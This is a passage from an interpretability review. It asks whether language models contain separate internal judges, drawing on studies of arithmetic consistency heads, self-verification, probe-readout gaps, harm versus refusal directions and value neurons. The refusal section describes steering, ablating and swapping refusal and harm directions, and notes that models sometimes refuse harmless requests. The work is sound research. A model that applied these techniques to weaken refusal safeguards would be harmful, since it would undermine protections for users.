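They then kept the edges that recurred across templates. In the general Qwen model, this left 245 edges for errors in the result and 53 for errors in the final answer, with 49 in common. The reported overlap of 0.92 is 49/53, the shared fraction of the smaller circuit. The Jaccard index, which divides by all 249 edges found in either circuit, is only 0.20. The small circuit lies almost entirely inside the large one but covers only a fifth of its edges. The 49 shared edges by themselves recover about 80%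 of the logit difference for both types of error, which suggests that the model handles both mostly with one mechanism. In the mathematical version of Qwen, the shared edges recover only 47%, so the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker there.

This mechanism relies on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower to middle layers that compare the two totals digit by digit. One of them, in layer 12 of the general Qwen model, attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the digit in the same position in the sum's result when the two are equal. If the totals are 13 and 13, both pairs of digits get high attention, but if they are 16 and 13, only the first pair does.

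These heads respond to whether two written numbers agree, without computing 5 + 8. A model that relies on them should therefore miss an error that occurs in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models usually missed such errors. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model labelled both the faulty and the correct solution correctly.

| Model | Error in the result | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
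|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

To test whether the heads control the verdict, the researchers ran each model on prompts with the same error in both places and replaced the attention pattern of two to six consistency heads with the one they have when only the result is wrong. The models then detected many more of the errors. But the researchers also multiplied the pattern by 3.1 to 3.4. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so this put the heads in a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but it probably exaggerates their usual influence.

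### A correct sum that arrives too late

All four models completed "5 + 8 =" correctly every time, so their arithmetic was not the problem. To find the circuits that compute these sums, Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the prompts off at the equals sign and used different numbers in the corrupted version. The circuits had 100 to 300 edges per template, mostly in the higher layers. Similarly, linear probes on the general Qwen model could decode the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 had already compared the written totals.

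The researchers suggest that this timing explains the missed errors. Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation: probes could partly read the correct sum in its middle layers, and it detected the most repeated errors. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of the mathematical Qwen model, which detected only 3% of those errors, so having the sum early enough is not sufficient for a model to detect them.

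In a transformer, information in layer 22 can only reach later layers, even at later tokens, unless the model writes it out as text and reads it back. Bertolazzi and colleagues bypassed this limit by taking the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so the copied state should contain the correct 3. The early layers then receive that state along with the written 6.

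In the general Qwen model, this raised accuracy on repeated errors by around 81 percentage points, without much lowering accuracy on errors in the result alone. The mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot, but Llama improved only modestly. The checking machinery in at least three of the models can therefore use a correct sum if it gets one in time. The experiment added a connection that the models lack, so it does not show that the machinery ever does this in an ordinary run.

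### Do different layers make a separate judge?

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe computation and validation as structurally dissociated. The two do differ in layers, but their difference in edges is partly a result of the method. The computation prompts end at the equals sign and call for a number, while the validation prompts continue to the final answer and call for a word such as "invalid". The search counts the same connection at two token positions as two edges, so a single mechanism used at both the equals sign and the final answer would look like two circuits.

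A model that produces and checks an answer in different layers could also be carrying out two stages of a single process. In the "Mary and John" circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy the other name are in different layers, but nobody counts them as separate systems.

The study does not test for a double dissociation, which would be the most informative result. This would involve removing the consistency heads and measuring addition, then removing the main components of the computation circuit and measuring whether the model still detects that 16 and 13 differ. The first half would be too easy to pass if addition were measured at the equals sign, where only one total is still to come and the model has nothing to compare. A fairer test would measure addition later in the text, after the model has read two totals. The study also does not test for transfer between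 the computing and checking circuits.

On the four criteria, the consistency heads do well on use, because patching them changes the verdict, and fairly well on robustness, because similar heads appear in four models and across eight wordings. Their independence from addition is plausible but untested. When a model accepts "16" twice, the heads' signal matches the output. The later layers contain the correct sum, which conflicts with the output, but the models mostly fail to compare it with anything.

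### Heads that recognise a solution

A model can also check its own attempts as it works. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the puzzle with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions in the right format. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, the trained model lists attempts and marks each failure "(not 28)" until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, which it marks "(this works)". Because this format was fixed, the researchers always knew where to look for the verdict.

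Starting from the output end of the network, they trained probes on the state just before "this" or "not". The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. They then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probes. Many of these neurons in the later layers promote words such as "correct" or "failed", in English or Chinese. Starting from the input end, they found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt when the model had reached that number.

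The researchers ranked the 33 heads by how strongly their output weights drive the "success" neurons. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, almost always made the model mark a correct solution as wrong and go on searching. The activity of the success neurons fell to near zero or below. Switching off the success neurons themselves only made the model less certain, and "this" usually remained its most likely next word, so the heads must also act through other components.

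Switching off the "failure" neurons as well had a larger effect, although one might expect it to help the model accept a solution. In this model, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative value, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The reverse of a failure vector often promotes words for success. Reporting a success detector and a failure detector as two judges might therefore count one signal twice.

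A little evidence also suggests that later processing uses the verdict. Lee and colleagues pushed the model's state along the probe's "success" direction when the model had not found a solution. In one example, the target was 46, but the model declared success at 52 and submitted that calculation as its answer. The false verdict led to the corresponding mistake, which is the kind of evidence Harding's criteria require. But Lee and colleagues give only three examples, and in one the model withdrew its claim of success and carried on.

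The ablation cannot show that checking is separate from solving, because the researchers switched the heads off only when the model was about to mark an attempt and left them on during the arithmetic in between. On all 300 test problems, the model had originally found and accepted a correct solution. A model that marked every attempt "not", a likely default since most attempts fail, would therefore give the same result as one that had lost the ability to check. Measuring the logit difference between "this" and "not" on both right and wrong attempts would show whether the model could still tell them apart.

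Lee and colleagues say they found a critical component, not a full circuit. Ranking the heads in other ways produced sets of 8, 12, 15 or 17 heads. Turning off any of these sets also disabled checking, if we count cases in which the model rejected a solution and later accepted it. Head 14 in layer 17 belongs to all of these sets, so they may be overlapping descriptions of one mechanism.

The results were weaker in other models. In Qwen2.5-3B before the extra training, switching off the 33 heads worked about as well, but switching off the three heads had only a partial effect. In a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, the researchers had to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads. Even then, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself, so it seems to have another way to check.

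In both studies, the check compares numbers that are already in the text. Lee and colleagues point out that many tasks don't state a target to compare against, so a model would have to check its answer against general knowledge. Their results do not show which components would do this.

### How much of a hidden verdict is a biased readout?

In a logic task by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions and was right 50% of the time, while a probe classified 89.8% of the cases correctly. Shifting the cutoff on the model's output score raised its accuracy to 81%, which accounts for 31 of the 39.8 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cutoff on 29 logical structures at a time and tested it on the thirtieth, so it did not depend on having seen the test cases.

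The fitted cutoff was about 2.93 instead of zero. An invalid conclusion might have an output score of 2 and a valid one a score of 4. The model would answer YES to both because both scores are above zero, while the fitted cutoff would reject the invalid one. These conflicting verdicts both depend on the same score. No intervention on the network can change the fitted cutoff's verdict without changing that score, so this is the same case as network A.

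The bias towards YES could still come from particular components, such as heads that raise the YES logit on every prompt. Removing these components might correct the answers, but they would not be judging anything, just as the fixed preferences in bracket matching were not.

If a biased cutoff is the main problem, accuracy should depend on how far the scores lie from zero, even when the ranking of the cases stays about the same. Villuri and colleagues tested this across five models, with 90 combinations of model, wording, meaningful answer labels and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the average score moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUC of the output score, which measures how well the score ranks the cases.

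A biased cutoff does not explain every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of words, its output score had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The score ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, which shifting the cutoff cannot fix. The 8-billion-weight model had a different problem, since 113 of its 1,200 free responses contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 84.8% on free responses but 94.2% when the researchers read its output score with a fitted cutoff. Neither failure needs a second judge to explain it, because the output score still separates the cases.

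The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a strong bias towards YES even in the version without later training, where its average score was 2.6 standard deviations above the cutoff. Rewards for agreeable answers during later training therefore can't fully explain the bias.

### Plausibility and the premises

Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusion, since its AUC was 0.817 when the model received no premises. The AUC rose only to 0.828 with the premises of a different problem, but to 0.962 with the right ones. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, about two thirds of the probe's performance is available from the conclusion alone, and the right premises add the last third. This division is rough because AUC is not additive.

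The result also depends heavily on the mix of errors. Of the 600 invalid conclusions, 527 reversed the polarity of the true one, for example by adding or removing "not". Such edits often leave traces in the sentence itself, and on a related set of negated conclusions the probe reached 0.933 without any premises. The premises helped the probe most when the edit only swapped the roles in a sentence, but just 46 cases were of this kind. A test set with more role swaps would better measure how well the model checks an argument.

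The task about an ant on a grid avoids the problem, because a wrong position such as (1, −1) is no less plausible than a right one. A probe that received only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500, or chance. When Qwen3-0.6B received the whole path of two or three moves, its output score reached an AUC of 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704. Plausibility can't explain this gap of about 0.12, and neither can the choice of cutoff, because AUC doesn't depend on one. The gap is the study's best evidence that the network holds information about correctness that its output score lacks. The researchers did not intervene on that information, so it is unknown whether the network uses it.

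### Correct answers that a model does not give

A probe can sometimes recover the correct answer itself, as well as a verdict on a proposed one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and recorded its state at the equals sign. They trained one set of probes to read the first digit the model was about to write, and another to read the first digit of the correct sum. Both were more than 90% accurate in the deepest layers. They had chosen the sums so that the model got half of them wrong. A probe that picked up only the model's own digit would therefore have found the correct one only about half the time.

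The probe might have done the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where probes could read the digits of the two original numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. If a probe could add those digits, it should also have found the correct sum there, but probes succeeded only in much deeper layers. However, the researchers think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information about the result than reading a clean copy of the right answer from the model.

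Such information could come from the same computation that produces the answer. Suppose the model's state supports 7 slightly more than 8, and 8 is correct. The model writes 7, but a probe trained on correct answers may learn that the second-ranked digit is usually right in such states. Comparing the probe with the model's own logits for the ten digits, after correcting any consistent bias, would show how much information the probe adds beyond the logits. The main experiments do not include that comparison.

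Sun and colleagues could predict whether the model's digit was right with more than 90% accuracy, either by comparing the two kinds of probe or by training a single probe on the model's mistakes. Without further training, these detectors were still about 85% accurate on additions inside longer written solutions, which is good evidence that they had not just learned the format of the original prompts. The researchers then used one detector to choose which steps the model should redo. It correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but the model corrected at most 21 of them (11.8%).

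The runner-up problem is more serious if a probe trains only on mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, trained a last-layer probe on trials in which the model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. The probe recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing, which the paper takes as evidence that the value is "present but not used". But a probe that sees only mistakes can learn that the model's top candidate is always wrong. If the right value usually ranks second, picking the runner-up will usually succeed. One could check how often it ranks second in the logits, which the model computes from the same last-layer vector.

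However, output scores do not always account for a probe's results. Villuri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues that ranked possible answers to factual questions by hidden states and by the model's token probabilities. The hidden states ranked the answers better, with a relative gap of 40%. Shifting the cutoff can't close this gap, because it doesn't change how either score ranks the answers to a question.

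A detector can also predict mistakes by recognizing hard questions, without any information about the particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this in models that run the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. But they could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when models wrote their own conclusions. Before the answer began, four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new structures better than any probe did. Comparing several attempts at one question is therefore a much better way to look for an internal check.

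### From a probe to an intervention

Good probe results identify the layers where information about correctness is available, measure how much of it is missing from the output, and give researchers directions to patch or ablate. But they do not show that the network computes or uses a separate verdict. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) went further and used probes to change the model's answers.

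They trained a "knowledge" probe to predict the right option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose. The knowledge probe's advantage over the model's own answers, shown in the table in percentage points, varied widely across tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
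|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | 9.3 | 29.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU STEM) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The large gains may partly reflect another biased readout. About half of the BBQ questions do not give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13 to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38 to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the models are biased toward definite answers. A fixed bonus for "undetermined" might remove much of the gap, as a new cutoff did for Qwen3-0.6B, but the main comparisons do not include this correction.

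The two probes read from nearly perpendicular subspaces in the later layers. The angle alone is weak evidence of two separate computations, because perpendicular directions can carry the same signal, as two neurons do when both copy one input. The readings from the two subspaces were moderately similar across questions, scoring 0.4 to 0.8 on a similarity scale where random subspaces scored at most about 0.2.

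The intervention, called KAPPA, takes both readings from the model's state and makes the smallest change that sets the prediction subspace to the knowledge probe's values. When Park and colleagues applied it to six layers, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, well short of its probe's 80.1%.

This is causal evidence that the prediction subspace affects the answer, but not that the model itself uses the knowledge subspace, because the researchers' formula carries the information from one subspace to the other. Accuracy should also rise if the researchers instead wrote the right options into the prediction subspace from an answer key. The probes also transferred poorly between many of the tests, although some transfers between similar tasks worked. The poor transfer is evidence against a single general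 mechanism for judging correctness.

The missing experiment is to remove the knowledge subspace while holding the prediction probe's reading at that layer constant. If later layers use the knowledge subspace as a check, the model should make mistakes on questions it normally gets right. If its answers stay the same, the model either does not use that information or has another copy of it.

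## Is judging a request harmful separate from refusing it?

When a chat model declines to help with money laundering, it may have computed both a verdict that the request is harmful and a tendency to refuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the verdict and the tendency usually agree. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" If the model's internal state marks that request as harmless, the model has refused despite its own verdict.

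### Two directions and the angle between them

Researchers usually look for both quantities in the residual stream by subtracting averages:

harm direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

refusal direction = average state on refused requests − average state on accepted requests

If the average state is (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, the harm direction is their difference, (2, 0). The cosine of the angle between two directions a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

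The names of these directions can mislead, because models refuse most harmful requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, computes its "refusal direction" from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, which could equally well define a harm direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used mostly the same requests for both directions, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The two directions differ mainly in where the researchers recorded the model's state. They took the harm direction at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction at the last of the few tokens that the chat template adds after the request to show that a reply comes next. On Llama2-Chat-7B, the cosine between the two directions was around 0.1.

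The measured similarity between harm and refusal directions depends heavily on which tokens they are taken from. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 on GPT-OSS-20B between a harm direction taken at the end of the request and a refusal direction taken at a later token. When both directions were taken at the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson calls the second result close to tautological, because the two contrasts overlap so much there. The comparison is rough, since the higher figure comes from rescaled activations, but it suggests that much of the low cosine is due to the change of token.

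Whether a cosine of 0.1 is low depends on what one expects by chance. Two random directions in OLMo-3-7B's residual stream have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.1 would be high by that baseline. But at the last template token, the model's activations vary mainly along about 15 dimensions. Pairs of random directions that match this variation have a cosine above 0.41 about one time in twenty, so 0.1 would be unremarkable at that token.

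Theoretical work gives further reasons for caution. In simulations from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), concepts tended to get nearly perpendicular directions whether or not they depended on each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction a network uses to write a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one it uses to read that feature, unless both vectors have limited length. Two different features can also have almost the same direction. According to *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), a cosine of zero guarantees only that a change along one direction does not affect a linear reading of the other.

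### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at requests on which harm and refusal disagree. They studied Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. For each layer and token, they computed the average state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored other requests by

cos(state, refused harmful average) − cos(state, accepted harmless average)

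A positive score means the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows the average score for each of the two kinds of disagreement.

| Request | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |

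The states group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. This held in all three models, although in Llama2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

The result for the end of the template is expected. The model predicts the first word of its reply from that state, so the state has to differ between replies that begin with "Sorry" and replies that begin with "Sure", whether or not the model has a separate judge. The result for the end of the request is more informative. The harmless requests came from a collection that uses alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle" innocently, so a detector of alarming words would have grouped them with the harmful requests.

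The division between the two tokens is incomplete. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fitted a linear readout for ten kinds of harm, such as harassment, at the last token of the prompt. The readout reached an average AUC of 0.937, so information about harm is still available there. Much of it may be about wording, since the readout already reached 0.903 at the first block. All of these results are correlational.

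### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues tested what the two directions do by steering the models, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. On Llama3, the harm direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. Refusals of harmless requests therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, because a model could refuse either because it judges the request harmful or because it has a stronger tendency to refuse.

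The accounts predict different results on the reply-inversion task, which adds a question after the request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No".

| Steering on a harmless request | If the direction stands for harm | If the direction stands for refusal |
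|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Refusal | Refusal |
| Request with the added question | "Certainly" | "No" |

Adding the harm direction changed many of Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, where the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harm direction changed answers to "No". Results were similar for Llama3 and for other wordings of the question.

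This is stronger evidence than a low cosine because it comes from an intervention, which tests how the model uses the directions. If "harm" and "refusal" were two names for one signal, adding either direction should move the answer the same way. The task also rules out that the harm direction just promotes certain words, since a direction that only favoured "Certainly" would not make the model refuse ordinary requests, and one that only favoured refusal words would not make it say "Certainly".

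The refusal direction, by contrast, behaves much like a push towards negative replies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for refusals of questions about events after a model's training data ends. With a strong enough push along a refusal direction in a late layer, nearly all of the 30 replies opened with refusal words, but only a third ended as refusals, while the others went on to answer.

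In the reply-inversion experiment, Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. This is a weakness, because the two interventions differed in place as well as direction. In a further experiment without this difference, they computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several tokens and added each one to the same tokens, those before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama3, the direction from the end of the request changed the answers most.

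Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task with other models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a control that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. There, the harm direction flipped no answers and instead pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence in this second study therefore comes only from Qwen, and the cosine of 0.16 on GPT-OSS is correlational.

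### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Suppose a state has two coordinates. An early layer writes a harm score m into the first, giving (m, 0), and a later layer copies it into the second, giving (m, m). The two directions are perpendicular, but the second score depends entirely on the first. If an experimenter sets the first coordinate to zero before the copy, the second will also be zero.

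Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter condition. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(state, a) = cos(state after removing b, a)

cos(state, b) = cos(state after removing a, b)

The removal applies from layer to layer, so the later states include its knock-on effects. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues constructed a second refusal direction perpendicular to a standard one. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They also trained directions to meet the stricter condition, and these barely affected each other. However, they measured this only at the last token of harmful requests, so a pair that passes might still interact at other tokens or on other requests.

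If refusal depends on a judge's verdict, the judge should fail this test in one direction, because removing the verdict should change refusal. Changing refusal must have little effect on the verdict if the judge is separate, but a transformer's design can guarantee this even if the judge is not separate. Each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a change at the end of the template cannot affect the state at the end of the request. A useful test would therefore also measure how the model uses the verdict, such as when it answers a question about harm.

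### What refusal draws on in four models

Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal responds only to harm or to moral content more broadly. The method, a form of interchange intervention, swaps internal states between "request twins", such as a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help managing them honestly. The swap moves the model's state along both the refusal direction and a second direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

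The study then restricted the swap to the directions that best separate moral from neutral text, and measured

R = effect of the restricted swap / effect of the full swap

In OLMo-3-7B, R for moral judgement rose from 0.05 with 1 direction swapped to 0.46 with 3, 0.59 with 8 and 0.66 with 16. For refusal, R rose from 0.03 with 1 direction to 0.27 with 3, then fell slightly to between 0.22 and 0.24 with 8 and 16. Swapping the harm direction alone gave an R of 0.33 for refusal. Adding moral content beyond 3 directions thus moved judgement further but not refusal, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on harm.

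| Model | R for refusal | R for moral judgement | R for refusal, harm direction alone | What refusal reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Harm |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Harm |

The results for OLMo-3, Llama and Qwen come from interventions, although Reblitz-Richardson treats only OLMo-3 as the main causal test and the others as a check on whether the pattern holds in other models. The GPT-OSS result is correlational. When the model is writing out its reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral directions.

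Even the causal results are tentative. The OLMo-3 experiment used only 42 pairs of twins, and the one confidence interval reported for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The contrast also depends on the layer. The table shows OLMo-3 at layer 16 and Llama at layer 12. At layer 12, the gap for OLMo-3 was much smaller, with scores of 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The experiments also measured movement along internal directions, which does not necessarily change what the model writes.

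In a removal experiment on OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction at layer 16 changed half of 100 decisions about whether to refuse, while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed, from 74% to 75%. Removing the judgement direction left that accuracy at 76% but raised refusals from 62 to 74. Removing five random directions changed no refusal decisions. This is not a double dissociation, because removing the judgement direction affected refusal but did not reduce accuracy on moral judgements.

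### A separate judge or two stages of one pipeline

A model's state can mark a request as harmful whether or not the model refuses it, and changing that state can have a different effect from changing the tendency to refuse. The causal evidence comes from a few open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and warn that larger models may differ.

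The finding fits two accounts. A separate subnetwork might classify the request as harmful or harmless, with its output serving as one of several inputs to refusal. Or harmfulness might be an intermediate value in a single computation from request to reply, as a + b is in computing (a + b) × c. Under either account, harmfulness would be computed before refusal, the directions for the two would differ, and steering towards harmfulness would produce refusals.

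*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) shows the order of the stages most clearly, in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing up to layer 18. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer. But when the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. Refusal in this model may not depend on that signal, or later layers may detect harm along a different direction from the one that separates the averages for harmful and harmless requests.

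The reply-inversion task gives the judge account some support, because the state that produces refusals also affects an explicit answer about harm, which a state used only for refusal would not do. But ordinary reading comprehension could supply the information about harm used in both, just as it supplies the request's topic. On OLMo-3, the harm direction also accounts for only about a third of the change in refusal under a full swap.

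An experiment in *SafeDepth* (2026) comes closer to separating these accounts. The researchers took the layer 16 state at the last token of a harmful request and inserted it into a run on a harmless one. This changed whether the reply was framed as a refusal, but the reply still dealt with the harmless task. A swap can therefore transfer the tendency to refuse without the content of the request. Because this swap replaced the whole state at the token where refusal forms, it may have transferred the decision to refuse rather than a judgment that the request was harmful.

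All these experiments change states, and none identifies the components that compute whether a request is harmful. Reblitz-Richardson did trace the refusal signal in OLMo-3 to the components that write it, which were many attention heads and MLP blocks. It took 67 heads to account for 80% of the heads' specific contribution, and none of the top ten simply copied the harm signal.

A researcher who has identified candidate harm components could run a harmless request while replacing only those components' outputs with their outputs on a closely matched harmful request. If the components form a separate judge, the model should start to refuse and should say that the request could cause harm, while still describing correctly what the request asks for. If judging harm is just one stage in reading the request, the same swap should also distort that description. A second intervention, on the components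 that produce refusal, should then change whether the model refuses but not whether it says the request could cause harm. The researcher would also need to test requests that the model declines for other reasons, such as questions about events after its training data ends, because a judge of harm should have little effect on those refusals.

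## Do language models contain an internal monitor or value system?

So far, every verdict has been about something in the text, such as a sum, an argument or a request. Some researchers claim that language models also track their own state, for example by estimating their chance of success, detecting that their output has gone off course, or reporting that someone has altered their activations. Such a judge would be more general than a checker of sums, because it would apply to whatever the model was doing. But several control experiments by the same researchers point to simpler explanations.

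### A probe for expected success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for a signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They use "value", a term from reinforcement learning, to mean the probability that the model will finish a half-written solution correctly. If 7 of 10 continuations lead to the right answer, the value is about 0.7.

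Their "value neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream, not units inside an MLP block. To find them, they trained a small neural network as a probe on one layer. The probe gives an estimate V after each token, and training shrinks the squares of the differences

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

Here s_t is the text up to token t, and γ is a constant just below 1. After the last token, the difference is the actual result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the last estimate. For example, if the last three estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the answer is wrong, the final difference is −0.9. Training then lowers the last estimate, which in turn lowers the earlier ones.

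The researchers then pruned the probe by summing the absolute weights that connect each coordinate to its first layer and dropping the coordinates with the smallest sums. With less than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They found coordinates like these in Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

Pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but not that the other 99% lack the information. The signal is also modest at the end of the question, before the model has written anything: the value neurons reached an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two tests, measured at whichever pruning ratio worked best. Question length alone reached 0.62, and on Qwen3.5-0.8B it beat the value neurons on both tests. Much of the probe's signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of the response the AUC was mostly above 0.8,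 but by then the text itself may show that the solution has gone wrong.

### Why would removing a judge stop the solving?

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B further trained with reinforcement learning, which solves 75.2% of the MATH500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, with a probe for the next token, or with Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of both weights and activations. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent.

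| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

These coordinates clearly matter, but the size of the effect makes it harder to claim that they hold a judgement. The ablation in layer 5 left an accuracy of 1.2%, whereas a model that had lost only a running estimate of its progress would presumably still get the easy problems right. If the model uses that estimate to choose its next step, losing it might explain a moderate drop in accuracy, but probably not one this large.

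The coordinates seem more likely to carry information that the model needs to solve the problem and that also happens to predict success. Suppose a model solves 90% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems. A coordinate that distinguishes algebra from geometry will then predict success quite well, and zeroing it will remove information the model needs. Layers 2 to 5 are near the start of the network, where one would expect this kind of information.

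Xu and colleagues argue that the value neurons are specific to reward because zeroing them in layer 2 largely spared factual recall. Accuracy fell by 38.2 points on MATH500, 40.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 16.0 on ARC (school science), while it rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. This is a one-way dissociation, so it could be explained by some tasks being more fragile than others, as with Lashley's mazes. A mathematical solution is much longer than the name of a person or a city. If the damage caused a fatal error at 1% of tokens, 95% of 5-token answers would contain no such error, compared with only 13% of 200-token solutions.

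The comparison also covers only layer 2, where the ablation harmed mathematics least. In layer 5, factual recall might have collapsed too. The comparison tests only problem solving and factual recall, and neither is a judgement. To show that the value neurons form a judge, a researcher would have to measure judgement directly, for example by asking the model how confident it is, and find an ablation that impairs judgement while the model can still solve problems.

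*Refit the Probe* (2026) offers an easier check. It warns that deleting a probe's direction from the activations does not remove the information the probe read, and it recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting an ablation. The warning is about single directions, but the check would also work for zeroed coordinates. If a new probe trained on the remaining 99% of coordinates can still predict which problems the intact model solves, the damaged model cannot be failing because it lost that information.

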